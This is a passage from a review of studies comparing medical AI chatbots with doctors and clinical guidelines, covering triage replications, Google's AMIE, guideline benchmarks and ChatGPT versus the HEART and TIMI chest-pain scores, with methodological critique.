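The p-values make the averages look more certain than they are (p = 0.020 for the 3.1-point drop). A 3.1-point difference is about two of the 60 vignettes, and the calculation treats the six models' results on the same vignette as independent. Almost all of the drop came from three models. Claude Opus lost 9.2 points, GPT-5.3 Instant lost 7.5 and Claude Sonnet lost 3.8, while the other three stayed within a point of their scores with the original prompt.

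Instructions can affect accuracy as much as the answer format does. In another test, the researchers told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest in the paper, but this result came from a single run.

### From 17% to 50% on the same four vignettes

The format mattered much more for the four emergencies behind the original headline. The table shows how many responses counted as D, with both counts where the two adjudicators disagreed.

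| | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
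| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

None of the free-text answers to the patient's wording advised these patients to stay at home or wait for weeks. Every under-triage rating the adjudicators gave was a C ("within 24 to 48 hours"). For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The researchers had told the adjudicators to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice, which left "today". That falls between C and D ("now"), and the adjudicators usually chose C. When the models had to choose a letter for the same message, they chose D.

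By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers in the test made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. In a real conversation the patient could reply. The psychiatric triage study reduced this problem by requiring every message to contain all the facts needed to choose a triage level. The Mount Sinai vignette leaves out the glucose reading, which someone with type 1 diabetes can usually take at home.

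Fraile Navarro and colleagues overstate their result when they write that "identical advice" scores differently as prose and as a letter. The models wrote a new response in each format, so they may have recommended more urgent care when they had to choose a letter, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Adjudicators could check this using responses to the original prompt, which contain both an explanation and a letter. If they scored the explanations with the letters hidden, any mismatch would come from the scoring alone.

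It is also a coincidence that the 50% is so close to the original 51.6%. ChatGPT Health answered with letters, so no adjudicator rounded its advice down, and it chose C for the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses. The 16.7% does not show that ChatGPT Health would have done well in a fairer test. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, whereas the replication used leading models without ChatGPT Health's own settings. The replication also used only the plain variants. ChatGPT Health gave four answers to those, and one (25%) was below D, but four answers are too few to show whether it did worse than the other models.

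The plain variants may have made the replication's models look safer than they are. Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that the models recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in every structured run. But when they ran all 16 variants of the symptoms-only vignette on Claude Opus, it recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a reassuring remark from family or friends and in only one of the eight with such a remark.

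### Two model adjudicators and one clinician

The two adjudicators, a GPT model and Claude Opus, disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers. That is tolerable for an average over 60 vignettes, but it matters a great deal for an average over only the four emergencies. Of the six answers to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette with the original wording, one adjudicator classified one as an emergency recommendation and the other classified five that way. Across all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% according to one adjudicator and 25% according to the other, and the table reports the average, 35.4%.

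A clinician who did not know the adjudicators' scores checked a sample of 24 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones. In a second pass over the 15 most disputed, the clinician read the advice the same way as at least one adjudicator every time. The clinician disagreed more with the answer key, choosing a triage level within its accepted range in only 6 of the 15, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

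Ramaswamy, by contrast, told NBC News that "any doctor" would send an under-triaged patient from the study to the emergency room, according to Medical Economics. The clinician in the audit evidently disagreed in at least some cases. Because the audit involved only one clinician and deliberately difficult answers, it can't show how common that view is or that 60% of the labels are mistaken. It does show that some of the models' recorded errors are disagreements between doctors. Several outside doctors could label all 60 vignettes without seeing the guideline file, and the share who choose D for the asthma patient would be more informative than either opinion.

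The clinician rated the advice as safe in 20 of 23 answers. This is somewhat reassuring about advice such as "be seen today", but the rating comes from the same small sample, and nobody knows whether patients who read that advice would seek care that day.

### The original team's defence

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the replication, but they had already answered much of its argument during peer review. A reviewer objected that real patients don't write such prompts and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues confirmed that they had not tested any other wording, defended the letter choices as reproducible and less open to subjective interpretation, and added as a limitation that a forced choice may miss hedged advice.

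The replication partly supports them. Letter answers avoid disagreements like the one between two adjudicators who got rates of 46% and 25% from the same answers. But a reproducible score can still change with the wording of the question, as the first asthma experiment showed.

They also argued that the chatbot's error rate would probably be higher in real use, because tidy, complete vignettes are the best case for it. Their results for emergencies don't support this. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergency in 56.2% of responses when given the measurements and 46.9% when given only symptoms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Real patients may well get worse advice because they leave things out or misdescribe them, but this study can't show that.

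OpenAI also objected to the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". That objection applies equally to the free-text half of the replication, which ended each conversation after one answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment. In such a test, the diabetic patient could report a glucose reading, and the researchers would score what the chatbot advised next.

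## Tests in which a guideline supplies the right answer

For the ChatGPT Health test, three physicians used guidelines to write an answer key but did not show those guidelines to the chatbot. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, with 21 primary care doctors who treated the same simulated patients over three visits. In this study, both AMIE and the doctors could read the guidelines behind the cases. Specialists rated AMIE's treatment plans at least as highly as the doctors' on nearly every measure. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper on 17 June 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced it the same day in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*.

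Good doctors often disagree about management, which makes guidelines an appealing answer key. However, a model or physician can then score well by finding and copying the right guideline, without much clinical judgement.

### Three visits with an actor

Clinicians in Canada and India wrote 100 scenarios, two for each of 50 conditions, from asthma to Parkinson's disease. In the harder scenario of each pair, the patient gives inconsistent information, has more than one disease, or both. Each scenario has a definite diagnosis and a reference treatment plan for every visit. The plan follows two British sources, a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and an entry in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians.

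Actors played the patients by text chat. They went through each scenario once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. At the second and third visits, the actors reported new symptoms, test results and the effects of treatment. The doctors, 11 in Canada and 10 in India, had a median of nine years' experience after training. They could take notes and reread the earlier conversations.

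After each visit, AMIE and the doctor each filled in the same questionnaire. They listed possible diagnoses, chose up to three guidelines from each source, and wrote down the tests, treatments and follow-up they recommended. They also recorded whether they had deliberately departed from a guideline, and why.

Specialists in the relevant field read all of this without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had produced it. They judged the plans on 15 criteria, six of which concern the use of guidelines. One specialist rated each case for the preprint, and three did for the *Nature* version, where the researchers used the median rating.

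### How AMIE used the guidelines

The library contained 627 documents, of which 100 were directly relevant to the scenarios. That was too much text for Gemini, the language model behind AMIE, to read at once. While one part of AMIE talks to the patient, another prepares the plan:

- it writes up to five search queries about the patient
- it compares them with the titles and summaries in the library and selects about six documents, typically 30 to 50 pages each
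- it drafts four plans without looking at those documents
- it merges the drafts into one plan with the full text of the documents in view, and adds references to individual recommendations

In trials on 20 other scenarios, the search retrieved more than 90% of the guidelines that the case writers had used, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026). AMIE therefore usually had access to the guidelines on which the answer key was based.

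A plan can cite the right document and still be incomplete. In one sample plan, for a man who may have a phaeochromocytoma (a rare hormone-producing tumour), AMIE cited the right BMJ document for the blood and urine tests. A peer reviewer who looked up the document noticed that AMIE had left out genetic testing.

The researchers explain in *Peer Review File* (2026), *Nature*'s published record of the reviews, that the doctors had the same library as AMIE throughout the study and could read it for as long as they liked after each consultation. But AMIE could process two or three hundred pages in under two minutes, which no doctor can do. The researchers also acknowledge that doctors in Canada and India may not have been familiar with British guidelines.

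### What the specialists thought of the plans

The table gives the results from *Peer Review File* with three specialists per case. Each cell shows the share of favourable ratings, first for AMIE and then for the doctors.

| Criterion | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| No significant error | 96% / 90% | 96% / 91% | 98% / 89% |
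| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Inappropriate treatments avoided | 97% / 90% | 99% / 91% | 98% / 92% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91% / 78% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |
| Treatments refer to a guideline | 100% / 92% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 86% |
| Applicable guidelines selected | 91% / 87% | 92% / 94% | 91% / 92% |
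| No conflict with guidelines, or a justified one | 88% / 81% | 86% / 82% | 85% / 83% |

The doctors' plans fell short mainly because they left things out. AMIE led by 21 to 28 points on recommending appropriate treatments, but by only 6 to 8 on avoiding inappropriate ones. Its largest lead was on precision. A precise plan names the drug, dose and duration. A vaguer one might just recommend an antibiotic, and somebody would have to fill in the details before the patient could take it. In a clinic, however, prescribing software often supplies the usual dose, so the doctors' short typed answers may understate what they would have prescribed.

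Using more specialists also changed some of the findings. In the preprint, AMIE was significantly better at selecting guidelines on the first visit, by 92% to 76%. With three specialists per case, the gap shrank to four points and was no longer significant. Another result from the preprint disappeared after a peer reviewer asked how a difference between 100% and 98% in appropriate follow-up could have a p-value below 0.001. The researchers traced the result to an error in how their software counted the cases.

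The *Nature* supplement reports a kappa above 0.8 for 41 of 46 criteria, but this kappa measures whether the specialists agreed that AMIE had done at least as well as the doctor. A tie counts as "at least as well", so three specialists could agree perfectly while disagreeing about whether either plan was good. This version of kappa also fixes chance agreement at 50%, which raises the score when the ratings are lopsided. The figures therefore support the claim that AMIE was seldom worse than the doctor, but they are little help in judging how consistently the specialists would grade a single plan.

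It is also unclear whether the doctors performed as they would in practice. One peer reviewer, a physician, read two sample consultations and thought that the doctor in one of them had behaved unrealistically by jumping to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis without asking enough questions. The researchers replied that they had picked the samples to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, and that doctors' performance varies in real life too. Two hand-picked consultations are too few to settle the question. But with 21 doctors and about five scenarios each, a few poor performers could noticeably lower the average, and the study's significance tests treat the scenarios as independent even when the same doctor handled them.

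### Clinical judgement or access to the answers?

Part of AMIE's lead comes from its design. Its developers built it to attach references to its recommendations, so its perfect score for referring to guidelines is weak evidence of clinical skill. Its scores for following the guidelines are better evidence, since AMIE still had to get enough information from the patient to apply the right passage. But the specialists were still giving it credit for agreeing with documents that its software had just retrieved.

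Access to guidelines can't explain all of AMIE's lead, because the specialists also preferred its plans on criteria that don't mention guidelines. AMIE led by 16 to 23 points on whether the whole plan was appropriate. The specialists could judge this from their own experience, much as the MYCIN judges did, although an expert who usually follows guidelines will also tend to approve of plans that follow them.

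The researchers could have measured the effect of the library by withholding it from AMIE and the doctors in half of the scenarios. They did something similar only in a simulation, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash both played the patients and judged the results. It judged AMIE's plans appropriate after 72.3% of visits with the part that reads guidelines and 75.7% without it. In a version of AMIE with simpler instructions, adding that part raised the figure from 69.7% to 78.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is newer than the model behind AMIE, reached 95.0% with simple instructions and no guidelines.

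These results suggest that a better language model may matter more than a guideline library. The evidence is weak because Gemini 2.5 Flash was judging its own plans in the last case, and the simulation left out the criteria about guidelines. When the researchers used another Gemini model as a judge during development, it rated AMIE's plans higher than the case writers' reference plans 75% to 95% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to a bias towards machine-written text.

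A separate test of drug knowledge varied whether the doctors and AMIE had access to drug information. Palepu and colleagues used Gemini to write 600 multiple-choice questions from American and British drug information, and pharmacists corrected them and rated their difficulty. Three doctors in each country answered the questions for that country, first from memory and then with the relevant drug information. AMIE also answered both ways, but had to find the right entry itself.

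| Correct answers | From memory | With drug information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier questions, doctors | 46.5% | 67.4% |
| Easier questions, AMIE | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Harder questions, doctors | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| Harder questions, AMIE | 50.6% | 57.9% |

The information helped the doctors and AMIE by almost the same amount. On the easier questions, AMIE led by about six points with or without it, and neither difference was statistically significant. AMIE would have led by 27 points if only it had been able to look things up, and the doctors would have led by 15 if only they had. Unequal access can therefore exaggerate a difference or reverse it.

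AMIE's lead of nine or ten points on the harder questions was significant under both conditions. However, the questions aren't typical of everyday prescribing, because the researchers kept only those that Gemini could not answer without the drug information.

### Ten questions for 1,106 doctors

Yorgancıoğlu and Saglam Gurmen, in *Performance of ChatGPT and Gemini Compared with Emergency Physicians in NSTEMI Cases*, wrote ten multiple-choice questions based on the European Society of Cardiology's 2023 guidelines. The questions concern NSTEMI, a type of heart attack that lacks the most recognisable sign on an electrocardiogram. In early 2025, 1,106 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments answered them online and got an average of 7.62 right. ChatGPT and Gemini each got nine right.

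The "emergency physicians" in the title are doctors who work in emergency departments. Three-quarters were general practitioners rather than specialists, and almost half of all participants had a year of experience or less. The 77 specialists averaged 8.19, less than one question behind the chatbots.

The chatbots were also told to answer "according to the 2023 ESC NSTEMI guideline", the guideline that defined the right answers. The paper mentions no such instruction for the doctors. However, nobody supervised the doctors, so some may have looked up the answers or asked a colleague or a chatbot.

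This test had more than a thousand doctors but only ten questions, whereas the Warsaw test had 150 cases but only eight doctors. The doctors' average on these ten questions is therefore very precise, but the questions are a tiny sample of what there is to know about heart attacks. If they were a random sample, a score of nine would be consistent with a chatbot that answers anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% of such questions correctly.

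Only 16% of the doctors correctly answered the ninth question, about when a patient needs urgent coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. That question accounts for more than a third of the points they lost. The doctors may have had a dangerous gap in their knowledge, or the question may have been ambiguous. The paper is inconsistent about whether ChatGPT missed this question or the fourth. It also reports significance tests for the difference between the chatbots and the doctors, but states elsewhere that no such test was appropriate.

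An examination like this can show which recommendations doctors don't know, which could help a health service plan training. It shows much less about how well they care for patients. The questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of options, whereas in an emergency department somebody first has to suspect a heart attack, read the electrocardiogram and decide which of the patient's complaints matter. In practice, doctors can also look up a threshold they don't remember. Yorgancıoğlu and Saglam Gurmen caution that their result doesn't establish that the chatbots are better at diagnosis.

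Even a simple yes-or-no test can be more informative if it reports wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately. *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) put 26 yes-or-no questions to four models about treatments that preserve the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, but included no scores from dentists. A wrong "yes" could lead a dentist to preserve tissue that is beyond saving, and a wrong "no" could lead to an unnecessary root canal treatment. When the researchers told Gemini that it was an experienced specialist, it gave wrong "no" answers more often, while its wrong "yes" answers stayed rare. Two models with the same total score could therefore pose different risks to patients.

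### Recognising advice and following it

A chatbot may recognise the right recommendation in a list and still not offer it in a conversation. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and used language models to extract 32,155 recommendations. For each recommendation, they generated a conversation in which a clinician applies it correctly. In one task of their benchmark, CPGBench, the model reads the conversation and has to identify the recommendation and the title of the guideline. In the other, the correct response is missing and the model has to supply its own.

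| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

All eight models in the study recognised recommendations more often than they followed them. GPT-5 and the small Llama model were equally good at recognising them, but GPT-5 followed them almost three times as often. A test of recognition alone would not have shown this difference, which matters more to patients than a difference in recognition. The models date from April 2024 to August 2025, so current ones may well do better.

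No doctors took the test, so there is no physician score to compare with the 63.2%. The 56 clinicians in the study only checked the extracted recommendations, the conversations and the scores that a language model had assigned. Some of the answers marked as failures may be good ones, because each conversation has only one recommendation as its correct answer, and a model might suggest something equally reasonable or follow another country's guideline.

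The models in CPGBench had to rely on what they had learned in training. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 16 models the full text of the relevant guideline. Each of its 7,458 test cases follows a path through a guideline's decision rules to one correct decision. The models reached that decision in 58% to 76% of cases when they received the whole case at once, but the best model reached it in 45% when it had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time.

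Some of the weaker models failed because they couldn't keep to the required format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99% of the conversations, so format problems don't explain its fall from 75.4% to 45.4%. A model that has the guideline therefore still has to find out which part applies to the patient, which makes AMIE's results more impressive than they would be on a simple open-book examination. But a language model wrote these cases to fit the guidelines' rules, and Chen and colleagues report no doctors' scores on them either.

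### When the guideline is the wrong answer key

A model or physician sometimes loses points for giving the better answer, most obviously because guidelines change. NICE's 2017 asthma guideline, NG80, allowed doctors to consider a short-acting reliever inhaler alone for adults with infrequent, brief wheezing and normal lung function. Its November 2024 replacement, NG245, advises against prescribing that inhaler to anyone with asthma without also prescribing an inhaled steroid. Whether a test marks the reliever alone as acceptable for such a patient therefore depends on which edition it uses.

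The *Nature* supplement lists NG80 as the NICE guideline for AMIE's two asthma scenarios. The preprint appeared about four months after the new edition, so the consultations may have taken place before the advice changed. But by the time *Nature* published the study, the asthma guideline in the answer key had been out of date for more than a year and a half. An outdated library can also favour the model, because a doctor who has heard of the new advice may depart from the old text, while a model that takes its plan from the library is likely to match it. CPGBench includes recommendations from as far back as 2015, so it could contain many that are outdated.

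Guidelines also differ between countries, because the available drugs, the cost of tests and the diseases differ. One of *Nature*'s peer reviewers asked whether the comparison with AMIE was fair to doctors from Canada and India, and whether they would have done better against their own countries' guidelines. The researchers added this to their limitations but did not rescore the plans. So nobody knows how much of AMIE's 13- to 18-point lead in following guidelines on treatment reflects better decisions and how much reflects the use of British guidelines.

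Patients with several diseases are also hard to test this way, because most guidelines deal with one disease at a time. Anti-inflammatory tablets are a common treatment for an arthritic knee, but they can harm someone whose kidneys are failing. The arthritis guideline may include a warning about this but no recommendation for such a patient who can't sleep because of the pain. Palepu and colleagues designed AMIE to read several guidelines together partly for this reason, and some of their harder scenarios involve more than one disease. But the two reference guidelines for each scenario concern a single main condition, so they may not contain the compromise that a good doctor would choose.

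Finally, a doctor may know the guideline and have a good reason not to follow it. Palepu and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, so a strict answer key could penalise experience. Their questionnaire reduced this problem by asking for the reasons. On treatments in line with guidelines, AMIE led the doctors by at least 13 points at every visit. The specialists also judged whether each plan was free of unjustified conflicts with the guidelines. On that criterion, AMIE led by between two and seven points, and the difference was never significant. The smaller lead suggests that the specialists accepted some of the doctors' departures. However, the two criteria aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only treatments and the second covers the whole plan, and AMIE's own score was lower on the second.

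## ChatGPT and the risk scores for chest pain

A guideline tool can be tested alongside doctors and language models, rather than used as the answer key, if there is independent evidence of the correct diagnosis. Chest pain suits this comparison because emergency doctors already use short scoring rules for it, and it usually becomes clear within weeks which patients had a heart attack.

*ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (Heston and Lewis, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4 with two of these rules, the HEART and TIMI scores. It used simulated patients, who had no outcomes. Later studies tested language models on real patients but did not compare them with a scoring rule.

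### The HEART and TIMI scores

About 20% of emergency patients with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, which means a heart attack or unstable angina, a condition that can precede one. *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment* explains that fear of missing these patients leads doctors to keep many others in hospital for hours or days. The HEART score, introduced in 2008, helps identify people who can safely go home. It predicts major cardiac events over roughly the next six weeks, usually defined as a heart attack, a procedure to reopen a heart artery, or death.

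A hypothetical 70-year-old woman smokes and has diabetes and high blood pressure. Her chest pain is sharp and gets worse when she presses on her ribs. Her electrocardiogram (ECG) is normal, and so is her level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Her score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious | 0 |
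| ECG | Normal | Non-specific changes | Clear signs of strain or damage | 0 |
| Age | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over | 2 |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more | 2 |
| Troponin | Normal | Up to three times the limit | More than three times the limit | 0 |

A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk and 7 or more high risk. The woman scores 4, so she would normally stay for more tests. With a score of 3, she could go home without a stress test, according to *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians*.

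One missing fact could therefore change her care. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) criticises a common benchmark for treating anything a patient's notes don't mention as absent or normal. If the woman's notes left out her diabetes, a program that followed this convention would give her 3 points. The score also depends partly on judgment, because somebody has to decide how suspicious the history sounds.

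The TIMI score has seven yes-or-no items worth one point each: age 65 or over, three or more risk factors, known coronary artery disease, recent aspirin use, repeated severe chest pain in the past day, ECG changes and a positive blood marker. The woman would score 2. TIMI's developers built the score from data on trial patients already diagnosed with unstable angina or a heart attack, not on everyone who arrives with chest pain. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* also criticises the yes-or-no items for ignoring differences of degree.

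### Five formulas from ChatGPT-4

Heston and Lewis generated 10,000 imaginary patients from the HEART items and another 10,000 from the TIMI items. They uploaded each set to a September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 in five separate conversations, each time asking it to rate every patient's risk of acute coronary syndrome and list the weight it had given each item. ChatGPT-4 had trouble keeping to the scores' scales, so the researchers had it use a scale of 0 to 100 and converted the results.

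The ratings correlated strongly with the HEART score (r = 0.928) and the TIMI score (r = 0.898), but they differed from the HEART score in 48% of cases and from the TIMI score in 45%.

The weights suggest that ChatGPT-4 wrote one formula in each conversation and applied it to all 10,000 patients. The study therefore compares five formulas with each score, rather than 50,000 separate judgements. This is how the five HEART formulas would rate the 70-year-old woman:

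| | HEART | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly suspicious history | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Age | 2 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Three risk factors | 2 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| Total | 4 | 3.85 | 2.92 | 3.65 | 3.76 | 2.92 |
| Rounded | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Three of the formulas put her at moderate risk and two at low risk, although nothing about her had changed.

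The correlation can be high despite this inconsistency because it is measured over the whole range of scores from 0 to 10. ChatGPT-4's ratings for patients with a HEART score of 5 averaged 4.92, with a standard deviation of 0.80. That spread is small compared with the full scale, so patients with high scores still mostly got high ratings. But if the ratings followed a normal distribution, about half would be more than half a point from the average, which is enough to change a rounded score. The same spread largely explains both the correlation of 0.928 and the 48% disagreement. Correlation also ignores constant errors. If ChatGPT-4 had added two points to everyone's score, the correlation would have been perfect, but patients with a score of 2 would have moved from low to moderate risk.

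The choice of patients probably raised the correlation too. The distribution of scores looks as if the program gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability, which would put about 21% of patients in the high-risk group. In *Prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events with two risk scales*, a study of real emergency patients, 9% were in that group. A wider spread of scores makes a high correlation more likely.

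### Disagreement without a right answer

HEART placed 24% of the patients ChatGPT-4 rated as low risk in a higher risk group. Heston and Lewis warn that relying on ChatGPT-4 could lead doctors to send such patients home too early. That would be true if HEART's ratings were correct, but the patients were simulated and had no outcomes, so the study can't show which rating was better. All five formulas gave old age less weight than HEART does, and four gave more weight to a very high troponin level. These differences might make the predictions better or worse.

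The researchers also did not ask ChatGPT-4 to calculate the HEART score. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a review, describes a study by Safranek and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 put patients in the correct HEART risk group in every run, while ChatGPT-3.5 did so in 81.5%. Applying a published rule is evidently easier than inventing the same rule. For consistent scores, a hospital could also have the model extract the facts from the notes and an ordinary program add up the points, as *Unknown is not normal* recommends.

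The inconsistency between runs is a problem whichever formula is best, because two patients with identical findings should not get different advice by chance. But the 48% figure doesn't measure that inconsistency, because it comes from comparing the formulas with HEART, not with one another.

### Doctors' judgement and the HEART score

HEART is sometimes wrong too. In *Prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events with two risk scales*, none of the 108 low-risk patients had a cardiac event within 30 days, but that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. Heston and Lewis give the usual rate for low-risk patients as about 2%. In *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score*, Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues (2025) report an elevated risk at a score of 3, the highest score that still counts as low risk.

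Doctors' unaided judgement may be about as accurate as the HEART score, according to Dutch research that Boggs describes in *HEART score and clinical gestalt do just as well diagnosing ACS*. One of the researchers, Ewoud ter Avest, still called HEART the best available tool and recommended combining it with judgement. In urgent primary care, where doctors often lack troponin results, *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* reports that two modified versions of the score were safe but less efficient than unaided judgement.

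Other studies are less favourable to doctors. They often report the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk rating than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain* reports 0.82 to 0.83 for HEART among 2,800 patients in Istanbul. For doctors' judgement, the value was 0.75 in *Can Emergency Physician Gestalt "Rule In" or "Rule Out" Acute Coronary Syndrome*, by Oliver, Reynard and colleagues, and 0.64 in a study described in *Utility of the History and Physical Examination*.

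The case mix makes these figures hard to compare. The study that reported 0.64 excluded patients with clear ECG signs and patients the treating doctor thought should be admitted. This removed many of the patients doctors find easiest to recognise.

Studies can also differ in what they mean by "unaided" judgement. Smith, who summarised Oliver and colleagues' study for JournalFeed, noted that it could not separate judgement from other information. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis*, the treating doctors gave their estimate 90 minutes after the patient arrived, when they had already seen the ECG and the first troponin result. That study compares the doctors with both HEART and an algorithm on the same patients, but the algorithm reads ECGs and is not a language model.

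Outcomes are a better reference standard than agreement with a score, but they can still favour the score or the doctors. Doctors use troponin to diagnose heart attacks, and HEART gives points for troponin, so part of the score overlaps with the outcome it predicts. Reopening an artery, another outcome, is a doctor's decision, and a doctor who suspects heart disease is more likely to order the tests that lead to it. Deaths and later heart attacks are more independent outcomes, but they are rarer, and successful treatment prevents some of them.

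### Language models and real outcomes

*Evaluating the predictive accuracy of ChatGPT in risk stratification for chest pain* (Malalan, Zaboli and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4.0 on information from 178 patients at an Italian hospital. The area under the curve was 0.699 with the history and ECG, and 0.776 after two troponin tests. ChatGPT classified several patients who had cardiac events as non-urgent. The published abstract gives no results for doctors or a risk score on the same patients, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT did better or worse than usual care. *Potential and limitations of large language models in acute chest pain triage* (Shinde, Kanani and Bhimani, 2026) called for those comparisons.

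A much larger Chinese study did include doctors. In *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their model, TriageMaster-70B, on the records of 16,428 patients with chest pain, 5,210 of whom had an acute coronary syndrome. The model and a panel of 20 cardiologists received only each patient's account, medical history and vital signs. The reference standard was the final diagnosis, which could draw on ECG and troponin results.

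| | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Specificity implied by the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriageMaster-70B | 95.3% | 90.5% | about 88% |
| Cardiologists' majority vote | 91.0% | 86.5% | about 84% |

The model had higher sensitivity and specificity, so its lead doesn't depend on how one weighs missed heart attacks against false alarms. But Wang and colleagues had trained it on records from the same four hospitals, and familiarity with how those hospitals describe patients may have helped it. The paper also states that each of the 20 cardiologists reviewed every case, which is puzzling because it would have taken each of them nearly 1,000 hours at 3.6 minutes per case, the average in a smaller part of the study.

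In that smaller part, emergency doctors recorded their impressions of 512 patients before seeing the model's advice. These doctors saw the patients in person, so the accuracy of their first impressions would be a valuable physician baseline. But the paper reports only that their final classification agreed with the model's in 89% of cases.

In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured dangerous misses separately from overall performance. The models they tested and four Chinese emergency doctors ordered tests for patients from the Boston database and then gave a diagnosis. A language model scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the discharge diagnosis. A dangerous miss was a score of 1 or 2 for a patient with a condition such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung.

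| On 307 patients | Average score | Dangerous misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.41 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.21 | 22.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.96 | 34.4% |
| Doctors | 2.70 | 33.6% |

Llama-4-Scout had a higher average score than the doctors but missed slightly more of the dangerous conditions. The doctors are a weak baseline because they worked from machine-translated cases in an unfamiliar program, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. The HEART score could be compared on only part of this task because it isn't designed to find blood clots in the lung.

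In a registered study listed by Syfrah, GPT-4o and Claude are to calculate HEART scores and predict 30-day events for 600 patients, and three experts will supply the reference scores. The study would add the rule that the other studies lack, but the listing has no results yet.

### A model, doctors and a rule on the same patients

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain, and 100 of them are having a heart attack. Each patient gets three separate admission decisions, one from a language model, one from the treating doctors and one based on the HEART score with a cut-off of 4.

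| | Heart attacks caught (sensitivity) | Healthy hearts sent home (specificity) | Unnecessary admissions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 80 of 100 (80%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 | 89.0% |
| Doctors | 90 of 100 (90%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 270 | 72.0% |
| HEART | 96 of 100 (96%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 | 54.6% |

The model has the highest accuracy and misses five times as many heart attacks as HEART. Accuracy counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary admission as equally bad, which few patients or doctors would accept. If one missed heart attack is as bad as *k* unnecessary admissions, the total harm is:

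harm = *k* × missed heart attacks + unnecessary admissions

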